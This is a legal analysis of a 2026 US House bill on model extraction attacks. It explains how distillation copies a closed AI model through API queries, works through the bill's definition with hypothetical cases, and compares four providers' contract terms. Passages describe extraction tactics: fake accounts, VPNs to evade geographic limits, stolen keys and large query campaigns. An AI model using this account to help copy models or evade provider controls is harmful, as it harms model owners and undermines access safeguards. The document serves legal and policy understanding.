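# Improper querying of AI models under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026: definition, detection and attribution

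## The bill and the practice it targets

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) is a US House bill about copying an AI system by sending it many questions and training another system on the answers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China. Both are Michigan Republicans. The bill would require the federal government to identify foreign companies and people, chiefly in China and Russia, that have copied American models in this way. The government would then publish their names and consider trade and financial penalties against them.

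The bill calls the practice a "model extraction attack". Engineers use the broader term "distillation" for training one AI model on the outputs of another, which is common and often lawful. The phrase "improper" querying comes from the press. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), working from a draft, described the targets as entities that use "improper query-and-copy techniques". The story is dated 16 April in Universal Time, but it was still 15 April in Washington, the day the bill was introduced. Neither "improper" nor "query-and-copy" appears in the bill's definitions, which depend on whether the extraction was unauthorized. This is a narrower question than whether it was improper, and easier to check, because a model's owner sets out in a contract what users may do.

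One case illustrates the conduct the sponsors have in mind. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to build its own model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). This is only an accusation, and a finding under the bill would require evidence that someone queried Fable without permission, that Kimi K3 was trained on the answers, and that Moonshot was responsible for the accounts.

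### Reaching a model through an API

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The developer of a closed-source model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

A customer opens an account, accepts the terms of service and receives a key, a long secret string that identifies the account. The customer's program sends the provider a message containing the key, the name of the model and a prompt. The provider's servers check the key, run the model on the prompt and return the resulting text. The provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than an average word. It can also keep a query log, a record of which account sent what, when, and from which internet address. On a chat website, a person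 types prompts to the same kind of model. A program can send many more prompts than a person because it can run all day without a pause.

The bill defines an AI model as closed-source if its owner withholds the weights, a contract or terms of service govern its use, and outsiders, except those the owner has specifically authorized to host it, can reach it only through an API or another interface that the owner controls. A model whose weights anyone may download falls outside the definition, even if an American company made it.

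A customer who queries a model through its API in the ordinary way receives text, never the model's weights. Distillation uses that text to train another model. Some descriptions of the bill obscure the difference between this and stealing weights. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a local radio report, describes attackers copying "AI components like model weights and architectures", and the bill's opening statement of policy also lists weights and architectures among the things that attackers acquire. Someone who wants the weights would normally have to break into the servers or recruit an insider.

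### How distillation works

The method requires a teacher model, which supplies the answers, and a student model, which trains on them. The student's developer has usually already trained it on a large body of general text, so it writes fluently but does worse than the teacher at tasks such as mathematics or programming.

The developer first chooses prompts. To improve a student model's arithmetic, the developer might write or collect many thousands of word problems that vary in subject and difficulty, such as "Pens cost $2 for three. What do 12 pens cost?"

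A program then sends each problem to the teacher through the API and stores the reply. For the problem about pens, the reply might be "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs $2, so the total is 4 × 2 = $8." The developer can clean the collection before using it, for instance by discarding replies whose final number is wrong, or by sending the same problem several times and keeping the most common answer.

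Then the developer trains the student on the pairs of prompt and reply. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that the teacher produced, and adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity that training reduces is

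L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the student's probability for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that after "Twelve pens make" the student gives the word "four" a probability of 0.1. That word adds about 2.3 to L. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1. After many such adjustments over many thousands of pairs, the student produces solutions in the teacher's manner, including solutions to problems outside the collection.

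Replies with worked reasoning are much more useful to the copier than bare answers. If the teacher had returned only "$8", the student would have had a single number to match, and more than one method yields that number. The right method divides 12 by 3 and multiplies by 2, but multiplying 3 by 2 and adding 2 also gives 8. With 15 pens, the right method gives $10 and the wrong one still gives $8. More examples would eventually rule out the wrong method, but each requires another query. The worked reply shows the right method from the start and gives the student about two dozen tokens to match instead of one or two. The difference is far larger on a hard problem, where the solution runs to pages. Partly for this reason, some providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

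The copying is never complete. A student model learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher, including its mistakes, and a student that is too small or too weak to begin with cannot reproduce the harder material. An API customer also generally sees only the tokens the teacher produced, whereas the owner can train a student on the teacher's full set of probabilities for every token.

Even so, the saving can be large, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the research and computing behind the good answers, and the copier pays only for the queries and the student's training. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that Chinese companies can use distillation to get around American limits on the export of advanced chips. It also points out that a copier needs advanced chips to distill at scale and to train and run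 the student. Distillation thus replaces part of the computing that a developer would otherwise need, and it makes the remaining chips more valuable.

### Lawful uses of the same technique

AI companies routinely distill their own models. A firm trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of its large, expensive one (the teacher) so that it can offer a cheaper service or run the small model on a phone. Permission is not an issue because the same firm owns both models.

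Some providers sell distillation to their customers. An insurer, for example, might collect a large model's answers to questions about claims and pay the provider to fine-tune (further train) a smaller model on them. The contract allows this, and the insurer gets a model that does one job well at a lower price. Developers who publish their models' weights may also let others train on the outputs, depending on the license. University researchers distill models to study how much of one model's skill passes to another, how many examples that takes, and whether unwanted behaviors also pass.

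All of these projects follow the steps of the pens example. A file of prompts and replies from a licensed project could look exactly like one from a covert project. Licensed and covert projects differ in whether the teacher's owner gave permission and how the copier got access.

The bill's opening statement likewise calls training within the owner's terms "a legitimate research method" and treats it as fundamentally distinct from an attack. IAPS reports that a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 also recognizes legitimate distillation, both in developing open-weight models and in services that fine-tune models for customers.

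Public argument about the bill has been less careful with terms than the bill's text. "It's called model extraction, or distillation," Huizenga told WIRX, as if the two were the same. By that usage, a company that uses its own model to train a smaller one is extracting it. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student journal article, wrongly makes false accounts part of the definition of distillation, which would mean the same company is not distilling at all.

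### The bill's path through Congress

The House Committee on Foreign Affairs took up the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction, and approved it 43–0, according to IAPS. The bill advanced as part of a larger package of export-control bills, as Moolenaar noted the next day in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026).

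The introduced bill divided the work between two departments. The State Department would decide who had carried out extraction attacks and publish a list of the attackers, while the Commerce Department would consult the industry, receive companies' confidential reports, write to Congress and issue guidance on detection. At its 22 April meeting, the committee adopted a technical amendment from Huizenga that gave the State Department's duties to Commerce. In one passage, according to IAPS, the amendment removed the Secretary of State without naming a replacement. This was probably the sanctions clause, which had the president "acting through the Secretary of State" in the first version and mentions only the president in the later one.

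Under the amended bill, the Commerce Department, which already runs the export-control system, would both receive evidence from AI companies and lead the work of naming the attackers. Other agencies would still take part, because the bill requires Commerce to coordinate with the members of an interagency committee on export policy.

In June the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defense policy. Because Congress passes one every year, members often add measures that might not get through alone. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, listed H.R. 8283 among its requested measures and called for penalties that would make such attacks "cost more than they yield". Huizenga's proposal, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would have added the whole bill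 to the defense act as a new Division E. The House Rules Committee's page *H.R. 8800* (2026) identifies that print as the text of the authorization act for fiscal year 2027, as the Armed Services Committee had approved it.

Division E keeps the committee's switch to Commerce and otherwise changes little. IAPS had asked for an inquiry into whether antitrust and privacy law keep AI companies from sharing evidence with one another, and for reports at least once a year for five years instead of once a year for three. The June text includes neither. It repeats the definition of a model extraction attack word for word, including "coordinated matter" where the drafters must have meant "coordinated manner". Quotations from the bill in later sections use the 15 April text, with Commerce substituted for State.

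The House Rules Committee chooses which filed amendments may come to the floor, and for H.R. 8800 it allowed only those printed in its own report. The House Republican Cloakroom's list for *H.R. 8800* gives the floor amendments with numbers up to 320. Huizenga's name appears once, at No. 166, beside a measure on sharing missile technology with Australia and the United Kingdom. No entry concerns model extraction or distillation. The Rules Committee almost certainly did not allow the amendment, though the list skips No. 43. Because Division E was an addition to the print and not part of it, the defense bill whose passage House Republicans (2026) celebrated in July would then not contain it.

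H.R. 8283's prospects in the Senate looked no better that month. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a 15 July article on the senator's website, did not list it among the bills that Senate leaders planned to include in their version of the NDAA. The article named three: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. All three aim to limit China's access to AI chips or the equipment for making them.

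In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, which suggests that the chambers had not yet agreed on a common text. Negotiators sometimes add measures at that stage that neither version contained, so the final defense act could still have included the model theft bill. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill. On this evidence, H.R. 8283 had not become law by the start of December 2026, although a committee had approved it unanimously. If it is not enacted, alone or as part of another bill, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

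## Applying the bill's definition to a case

Section 3(11) of the bill defines a model extraction attack in one long sentence with three alternative endings, then adds a rule about inferring purpose and an exclusion. An official with a suspected case could work through it as five questions:

1. Is the model closed-source, and does a US person own it?
2. Did someone extract its capabilities without authorization?
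3. Was the purpose to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model?
4. Did the querying get around the owner's access controls, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using the model to build another? Any one of these is enough.
5. Did the training comply with the owner's terms, or did the owner expressly allow it?

The conduct is an attack if the answers to the first four questions are yes and the answer to the last is no. The official must then ask who carried it out, because the assessment the bill requires covers only an "entity of concern", which section 3(4) defines separately.

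These section numbers come from the U.S. House text of 15 April. The June amendment, the latest House text, puts the definitions in section 5003 and fixes none of the drafting problems discussed here.

### A closed model with an American owner

A model is closed-source under the bill only if it meets three conditions, on weights, terms of use and interface. The first is that the owner has not "willingly" shared the weights, so a model stays closed-source even after a thief posts its weights online.

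The bill's definition of a closed-source model is harder to apply when the model is hosted in the cloud. American developers often sell their models through other companies' cloud platforms, which may put a copy of the weights on those companies' servers. The condition about interfaces allows for hosts that the owner has specifically authorized, but the condition about weights does not. A company accused of an attack could therefore argue that the owner has willingly shared the weights with a third party and that the model is no longer closed-source. That argument would probably fail, because it would make the allowance for hosts pointless.

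The bill's definition of an attack covers only models with a US owner, although it doesn't mention the United States. The limit comes from section 3(13), which requires an "owner" to be a US person with enough rights over a model to authorize or restrict what others do with it. Section 4 also confines the government's assessment to models that "United States entities" own. Distilling a closed model is therefore not an attack under the bill if only a French company has rights over it.

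An American firm can count as the owner of a model it did not build, though. Its rights may come from a contract or license, and they may cover a single "version, instance, or deployment". Suppose the French company licenses its model to an American cloud firm and lets that firm decide who may use the copy on its servers. The American firm arguably owns that deployment, so querying it to train another model could be an attack. An American firm that downloads an open-weight Chinese model, trains it further and keeps the new weights private could also own the result.

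Section 3 does not define "United States person". Export-control law generally treats a company organized under American law as a United States person. Under that approach, the American subsidiary of a foreign group would be one too, whether it owns a model or queries someone else's.

### What it means to extract capabilities

In ordinary speech, a model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as solving equations or writing code. But section 2(3) of the bill, in its statement of policy, gives "model weights, model architectures, and other technical characteristics" as examples of capabilities. Distillation would hardly ever count as extracting capabilities in that sense.

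The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), follows the narrower usage. It describes the targets as foreign entities that "illicitly access technical characteristics" of American models to build another model. A lab that had distilled an American model could truthfully say that it had learned no technical characteristics of the model and had only stored its replies.

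The wording of section 3(11) supports the ordinary meaning. It refers to querying and to the use of "model outputs", and it lets officials infer purpose from the volume and pattern of queries. These would have little to do with the theft of a file of weights. A statement of policy may guide a court's reading of a statute, but it does not normally override the statute's working definitions. An agency or a court would therefore very likely treat capabilities as skills.

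The grammar of the definition causes more trouble. The definition begins with "unauthorized extracting" and continues "where such querying", although it has not mentioned any querying. Perhaps the drafters changed the opening words and forgot to change the later ones. All three alternatives that follow describe querying, so someone who breaks into a server and copies the weights seems to fall outside the definition, even though section 2 mentions weights. It is also unclear whether the person who extracts must be the person who queries, which matters when a lab trains on answers that someone else collected.

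The bill also does not specify how much skill must pass from one model to the other, or whether any must. Section 4 directs the government to count "attempted" attacks and assess the consequences of "successful" ones, but does not define when an attempt becomes an attack. Suppose a provider closes a group of accounts after two days, when their users have collected 50,000 answers but have not yet trained anything. The better view is that an attack has already taken place. The definition requires extraction *to* train another model, so training must be the purpose but need not have happened, and the users have already extracted the answers.

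To prove the accusation about Kimi K3, officials would have to connect that model to the queries, but the bill's definition doesn't require that connection. Officials could base a finding on the querying alone, although proof that a student model was trained on the answers would be excellent evidence of purpose.

The bill also doesn't define "unauthorized", which could mean accessing the model without permission or using its answers without permission. The two usually go together, but they would not if a provider barred customers in Hong Kong and had no rule about training, and a Hong Kong developer hid her location to get access and trained a model on the answers. She had no permission to access the model, but no term prohibited the training. The definition probably covers her, because she got around a geographic restriction and because the exclusion protects only training that respects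 the owner's restrictions on access as well as on use. If so, "unauthorized" adds little to the definition, and the result depends mostly on the fourth question, about access controls, credentials and terms.

### Another model, of any kind or size

The purpose must be to replicate, develop, train or improve "another AI model". That model need not be large, compete with the model that was queried, or belong to the person who sent the queries. The bill's June text does not define "AI model", although IAPS recommended adding a definition as part of a proposal to keep federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern.

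Suppose a Spanish retailer asks a closed American model to sort 2,000 customer emails into complaints, refund requests and everything else. The retailer then trains a small program on the results so that it can sort later emails without paying for the large model. The small program is itself a model trained on outputs. If the terms prohibit training any model on outputs, the retailer has carried out a model extraction attack under the bill's definition, even though nobody would buy the small program as a substitute for the large model.

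"Develop" and "improve" cover more than "train". An engineer at an AI lab might ask a closed model to find a bug in her training software or to grade her own model's answers. In the first case, she uses the closed model's skill to develop another model, but none of that skill ends up in the new model, so it is hard to argue that she extracted it. Grading is closer to extraction. If the grades determine which of its own answers her model learns from, the closed model's judgment shapes her model much as worked solutions from the closed model would.

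The definition also sets no minimum number of queries and requires no harm. The White House memorandum of April is narrower, warning about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Just Security's legal analysis of the memorandum and the bill. The bill's definition requires neither industrial scale nor a frontier model, so it would equally cover a small closed model that an American company built to read X-rays. Just Security nonetheless describes the bill's assessment as covering attacks on "U.S. frontier models".

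In practice, officials with limited staff and other priorities are unlikely to pursue a Spanish retailer. The Congressional Budget Office expects the reporting and information-sharing duties to add work for the equivalent of five full-time employees, and the bill's trade restrictions and sanctions to affect "very few additional people and entities". But the text would leave a later administration free to choose its cases differently.

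The bill's definition of an attack also does not require the querier to have known that the terms prohibited the queries. The bill applies the term "fraudulent account network provider" only to those who act "knowingly and intentionally", but the definition of an attack contains no such words. It requires only that the querier had the purpose of building or improving a model, which officials may infer from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries. A developer who misread the contract, or relied on an old version of it, still had the purpose of training a model and still broke the terms. An honest mistake might persuade officials not to pursue the developer, but it is no defense under the definition.

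### Breaking the owner's rules

The fourth question separates extraction from ordinary distillation, and conduct can meet this test in three ways. The first is to circumvent the owner's "technical, contractual, or other access controls", identity checks or geographic restrictions. A virtual private network (VPN) is a common tool for getting around geographic restrictions, because it routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere so that the user appears to be in another country. The second is to use "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials", which would cover an account in an invented name, a stolen API key, or an account opened by a lab posing as a marketing agency. The third is to break terms that specifically prohibit using outputs or interactions to build or improve another model.

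The word "contractual" in the circumvention test could make the test about terms redundant. If every clause of a contract counts as a contractual access control, then breaking any clause would meet the circumvention test, and it would no longer matter whether the terms "specifically" prohibit training. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. On the more sensible reading, a contractual access control is a term about who may use the model, such as a ban on customers in certain countries. Only the test about terms would then cover what customers may do with the answers.

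There is a smaller mismatch over who sets the rules. The test about terms covers restrictions set by "the owner or authorized provider", so it includes the contract of a cloud company that hosts the model. The circumvention test covers only controls that the owner implements. If the cloud company decides on its own to block users in Russia, a user there who gets past the block has not circumvented an owner's control, if the test is read literally. The user may still meet the definition by giving a false address when opening the account.

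A customer who uses an honest account from a permitted country, under terms that do not mention training, meets none of the three tests. The same customer would meet one if the provider banned training the following week and the customer carried on. Private companies therefore partly decide what the government may punish. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, cites unnamed experts who object that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, which makes them an unclear basis for federal sanctions. The article suggests that the bill should instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities.

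That change would exclude the Spanish retailer and the developer who misread the contract, but it would also exclude some of the conduct that worries the sponsors. A well-funded lab could open accounts in its own name, in a country the provider serves, and collect millions of answers in open breach of the terms. This would not count as an attack because it involves no account fraud. Requiring systematic extraction instead of fraud would exclude the small cases and still cover that lab.

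The exclusion in section 3(11)(C) protects training that complies with the owner's terms, falls within a "permitted exception" or has the owner's express authorization. The earlier parts of the definition already imply most of this, since training that breaks no rule meets none of the three tests. The exclusion matters mainly when the owner has made a side agreement. For example, an American developer's standard terms might prohibit training on outputs, while a separate license allows a Korean partner to do it. If one of the partner's engineers borrows a colleague's API key to send some of the queries, the credentials may be unauthorized, but the exclusion should still apply because the owner expressly authorized the training.

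The bill does not say who grants a "permitted exception", but given the rest of the sentence, it is presumably the owner. The bill has no general exception for academic research, safety testing or open-source development, all of which an owner's terms might restrict. 何 reports a recommendation to add explicit protection for open-source work and safety research.

### Whom the government can name

An "entity of concern" is any foreign person or entity that fits at least one of three descriptions. Subparagraph (A) covers those located or headquartered in a country of concern, and those whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. Subparagraph (B) covers those who operate under the direction or control of such an entity. Subparagraph (C) covers any foreign person or entity that "is conducting or attempting to conduct" a model extraction attack against a closed-source model that a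 US person owns.

The countries of concern are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and Russia. The government can add others only from Country Group D:5, a list in the export regulations of countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. The bill uses the list as it stood on 1 January 2026, so countries that joined it later would not be eligible. The government must also base any designation on its assessment of extraction attacks and publish the designation in the Federal Register.

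This list of countries has little effect on who can be named as an attacker, because subparagraph (C) does not refer to it. A company in Brazil or Germany that conducts an extraction attack thereby becomes an entity of concern. Under Section 4, identifying the entities of concern that have conducted extraction attacks therefore means identifying the foreign persons that have. Subparagraphs (A) and (B) still matter for account resellers, who may never extract anything themselves.

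The bill's operative words cover a German company, although it could argue that Congress never had it in mind because the full title refers to "foreign adversaries". The Congressional Budget Office also read the bill without a geographic limit, and wrote that export controls and sanctions would apply to "any foreign entities" that illicitly access American-owned models. A practical argument for this drafting is that a Chinese lab could set up a company in a third country and hide its control behind nominee shareholders, who hold shares on someone else's behalf. If that company sends the queries, subparagraph (C) lets the government name it without first proving who controls it. The drawback is that the subparagraph also covers every other foreign organization, including start-ups and universities.

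Subparagraph (C) may not cover entities outside the countries of concern that have stopped their attacks, because it applies to a person who "is conducting" an attack. The section 4 assessment covers entities that "have conducted or are currently conducting" one. A lab in Beijing remains an entity of concern after it stops, because it is still in China. A German company that stopped querying before the assessment began could argue that it is no longer an entity of concern and that the assessment therefore cannot name it. Officials would reply that this reading makes the past tense in section 4 meaningless for everyone outside the countries of concern. The text does not clearly settle the point, but Congress could do so by adding "has conducted" to subparagraph (C).

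### Six cases

In each of these cases, an American company owns the closed-source model. The company does not serve users in China, and its terms specifically prohibit training any other AI model on the outputs. The people are all foreign nationals, except in the US start-up case.

| Case | Is it a model extraction attack? | Could the government name the party? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab using false accounts | Yes | Yes |
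| Shanghai programmer using a VPN to write code | No | No |
| Beijing university team benchmarking the model | No, unless the aim is to improve another model | Only in that event |
| European start-up training on outputs against the terms | Yes | Yes, at least while it continues |
| US start-up doing the same | Yes | No |
| Lab training on a published dataset of another party's outputs | Probably not | Probably not |

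**A Chinese lab using false accounts.** A lab in Hangzhou opens 500 accounts in the names of invented Singaporean companies, sends three million questions about mathematics and programming, and trains its next model on the replies. It has evaded a geographic restriction, used fraudulent credentials and broken the ban on training, any one of which would have been enough. Because it is a company headquartered in China, it is an entity of concern under subparagraph (A). None of the drafting problems helps the lab much. Its best defense is to dispute the facts, by arguing that the accounts were not its own or that the replies were used for something else.

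A programmer in Shanghai uses a VPN server in Japan to reach the model and has it write code for an online shoe shop. The answer to the fourth question is yes, because she has bypassed a geographic restriction and may have given a false address. The answer to the third is no, because the shop's code is not an AI model and she does not intend to build one. Her location makes her an entity of concern, but that status has no consequence under section 4 unless she has also conducted an attack or supplied accounts to others. The provider can still close her account.

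The answer is less certain if she works for an AI company and the code she requests is part of its training software. In that case, she has evaded the provider's controls to use its model to help develop another. But as in the example of the engineer with a bug, it is unclear whether she has extracted the model's capabilities.

Suppose a university team in Beijing benchmarks an American model, which means giving several models the same test questions and comparing their scores. The team reaches the model through a VPN, sends it 5,000 mathematics problems, marks the answers and publishes a table of results. This breaks the provider's access rules, but it is not improper querying under the bill, because the team's purpose is to measure the model and measurement is not on the bill's list of purposes. If the team is also building a model and ran the test to choose which of the American model's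 solutions to train on, its purpose is to improve another AI model, and the querying meets the definition.

From the outside, the two projects could look identical, since both would send thousands of orderly questions on one subject by program from a university in Beijing. To defend itself, a team would need records of what it planned and what it did with the answers. A problem could also arise later if a student found the saved answers a year after publication and trained a model on them. The bill's phrase "the purpose of querying" suggests that the purpose at the time of the queries is the one that counts. On that reading, the student's project would break the terms but would not make the earlier benchmark an attack.

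**A European start-up training on outputs.** A company in Lisbon opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and collects 40,000 answers about Portuguese tax law. It uses them to train a small model for accountants. The owner's terms specifically prohibit this training, so the querying is improper even though the company deceived no one and evaded no access controls. Subparagraph (C) makes the company an entity of concern although it has no connection with China or Russia. If the terms prohibited only the training of competing models, the company could argue that a tax assistant does not compete, and the case would depend on the contract's wording.

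This case shows most clearly that the definition covers more than the problem the sponsors describe. The start-up's conduct is a fairly ordinary breach of contract, and the American company could deal with it by suspending the account. Commerce would probably never hear of it, because companies do not have to report to the department. If Commerce did, nothing in section 3 would allow the start-up to argue in its defense that its project was small or harmless.

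**A US start-up.** A company in Austin trains a model for American accountants in the same way. It has carried out an attack, because the definition does not depend on the attacker's nationality. But the government cannot name it as an entity of concern under the bill, because it is a US person and the category covers only foreign persons and entities. The model's owner would have to rely on its contract and on other law.

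If the Austin company is the subsidiary of a Chinese group, its status depends on the phrase "any foreign person or entity". "Foreign" most naturally describes both nouns, and on that reading the bill still does not cover the subsidiary. An official might argue that it describes only "person", so that any entity with a Chinese parent qualifies, including one in Texas. It would be safer to name the parent if the evidence showed that it gave the orders, because the public list covers those who "conducted or directed" an attack.

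A researcher in Toronto collects 100,000 of the American model's answers and posts them online. A lab in Shenzhen downloads the file and trains its own model on it. The lab has acquired some of the American model's skill, perhaps as much as if it had sent the questions itself. But it sent no queries, used no credentials and may never have accepted the owner's terms, so on the natural reading of "such querying" it has not conducted an attack.

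An official could use the loose grammar to argue that the lab extracted capabilities to train a model, and that the querying behind that extraction broke the owner's terms, even though someone else did it. The sentence barely allows this reading. It would make an attacker of anyone abroad who trained on a public file containing a closed model's answers, whether or not they knew where the answers came from. A court would probably want clearer wording before accepting that.

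The researcher in Toronto may be at greater risk under the bill than the lab. If she collected the answers so that others could train models on them, she had the purpose the bill describes, she broke the terms, and subparagraph (C) covers Canadians too. If she collected them to study the model's prose style, she lacked that purpose, and nobody in the chain has committed an attack, even though a Chinese model was trained on an American model's answers. The lab's position would change if it had paid her to make the dataset, because it would then have directed the querying.

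## Separating copying from legitimate use by contract terms

The six cases assumed a contract that prohibits training any other AI model on the outputs. Most of the large American providers are less strict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit customers only from building models that compete with their own, whereas SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, prohibits training any AI system. The bill's test about terms depends on what the provider specifically prohibits, so the same project may count as an attack on one company's model and as ordinary use of another's.

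### What four providers prohibit

Each company has a standard contract for businesses that use its API. A version dated 1 January 2026 replaced OpenAI's Services Agreement of 1 May 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks contract changes. The clause on training almost certainly stayed the same, because OpenAI's version for US federal buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats it word for word. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, ConductAtlas reports, and the clause was still on the company's website on 23 November 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March, and SpaceXSI last updated its *Terms of Service* (2026) on 27 October.

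| Provider | What customers may not train | Exceptions | Where customers may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models that compete with its products and services | Classifiers kept in-house; tuning OpenAI's own models | Listed countries only |
| Anthropic | Competing models | Express approval | Listed regions only |
| Google | Models that compete with services such as the Gemini API | None in the clause | Available regions only |
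| SpaceXSI | Any AI system | Permission in an order form | Anywhere not under comprehensive US sanctions |

The exceptions allow licensed distillation. A customer may use OpenAI's outputs to tune a smaller OpenAI model through the company's own service, and Anthropic and SpaceXSI can approve other projects one by one. None of the four clauses makes an exception for academic research or safety testing.

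OpenAI's contract already used the term "Permitted Exceptions" for its two exceptions eleven months before Huizenga introduced the bill. If the bill's drafters took the phrase "permitted exception" from contracts like this, they meant an exception that the provider grants.

No contract defines what it means to compete. Google's clause is fairly narrow, because it only bars a customer's model from competing with the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. OpenAI's covers all of its products, and it adds more every year. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover separate versions of ChatGPT for health care and for financial services. A start-up whose medical chatbot competed with nothing OpenAI sold in 2023 may now be in breach if it trains a new version on OpenAI's outputs, although the clause hasn't changed.

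Contract terms also differ in whether they restrict the use of outputs or access to the service. Suppose a Korean firm collects answers for its help pages and a year later trains a competing chatbot on them. The training breaks OpenAI's clause, which restricts what customers do with outputs. It may not break Anthropic's, which prohibits accessing the service "to build a competing product", because the firm had no such plan when it sent the questions. Either way, the firm would probably not have carried out an attack under the bill, because that depends on the purpose of the querying.

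The rules on location also differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep a list of the places they serve, and none of the three has included mainland China or Russia for a long time. SpaceXSI's agreement has no such list, but it excludes parties on US sanctions or export-control lists and anyone in a country under comprehensive US sanctions or an embargo. China is under a US arms embargo but not a comprehensive one, so a company in Shanghai that isn't on those US lists could apparently open an account in its own name, unless another SpaceXSI policy prevents it.

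This affects account resellers as well as labs. The bill defines a fraudulent account network provider by the location restrictions in the owner's terms. Someone who supplied Chinese customers with SpaceXSI accounts might break other terms, but there may be no location restriction to bypass.

### How the clauses have changed

OpenAI (2023) already prohibited competing models and allowed in-house classifiers in August of that year. The other companies have changed their terms more. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated 14 March, prohibited using its generative services to develop "machine learning models or related technology" of any kind. By 20 March 2024, Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited only models that competed with that API or with AI Studio. On 2 May 2024, Google added a ban on extracting or replicating the underlying models, which now covers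 "any component" of the services.

Anthropic's March terms for customers on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) contained nearly the same clause as its current terms, but did not mention resale, which the current clause prohibits without approval.

SpaceXSI's contract is the most recent to change. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May, prohibited customers from helping to develop any similar or competing product, distilling "model behavior", using tools to benchmark the service, and training their own or their providers' models on outputs. The October agreement replaced these prohibitions with the single ban on training any AI system. Its list of restrictions no longer mentions benchmarking, though customers must still follow a separate acceptable use policy.

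Customers usually get some warning before contract terms change. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them and do not apply retroactively. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes it considers material, and other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Its updates generally do not apply to order forms signed earlier, and an order form overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict.

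Two customers could therefore send the same queries on the same day under different rules. To show that one of them broke the terms, an official would need that customer's contract and any order form, as they stood on the dates of the queries. The terms currently posted on the provider's web page would not be enough.

### One hospital group under four contracts

Suppose a hospital group in Chile opens an account in its own name with a provider that serves Chile. It sends 50,000 old referral letters, with the patients' details removed, and asks which department should receive each one. It trains a small classifier on the answers and uses it to route new letters in its own hospitals. The group has paid for its use and hidden nothing, so it meets neither the bill's access-control test nor its credentials test, and only the provider's terms can make it an attacker.

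OpenAI's terms allow the project because the model mainly classifies data and the group does not distribute it to third parties. The hospitals that share it belong to the group, so they should not count as third parties. Even without the exception for such models, a program that routes letters in Chile hardly competes with ChatGPT.

Anthropic's terms do not mention classifiers, so they prohibit this one only if it is a "competing product". Anthropic could argue that the classifier replaces a service the group would otherwise have kept buying. The argument is weak because a tool that nobody else can buy does not compete in the ordinary sense. The group could remove the doubt by asking Anthropic for approval.

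Google's ban on competing models would not apply either, but its terms also bar customers from using the service in clinical practice. Routing letters is arguably office work, but the group would probably break that rule if it also had the model decide which patients needed urgent care. It would then lose the protection of the bill's exclusion, which covers only training that complies with the terms. It would not need that protection, because a ban on clinical use is not a ban on training, so breaking it would not be an attack.

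If the model is SpaceXSI's, the group has carried out a model extraction attack unless its order form permits the training. The group's lawyers could argue that "other artificial intelligence systems" covers only systems similar to the "foundation models" and "large language models" listed before it. But the clause begins with "any", and a classifier trained on 50,000 examples is an AI system by most definitions. Since the group is foreign and its querying meets the definition, the government could name it as an entity of concern.

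The hospital group's conduct and the small risk to American security were the same in each case. The date of the contract can matter as much as the provider. Google's broad terms of March 2023 would have prohibited the classifier as a machine learning model.

Selling the classifier to other clinics could also change the result with three of the providers. The group would lose OpenAI's exception and would have to show that the product did not compete with OpenAI's, which would be harder now that OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for health care. With Anthropic and Google, competition would be a more serious question than it was for in-house use. With SpaceXSI, the sale would make no difference because its terms already prohibited the training.

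### Who else could be at risk

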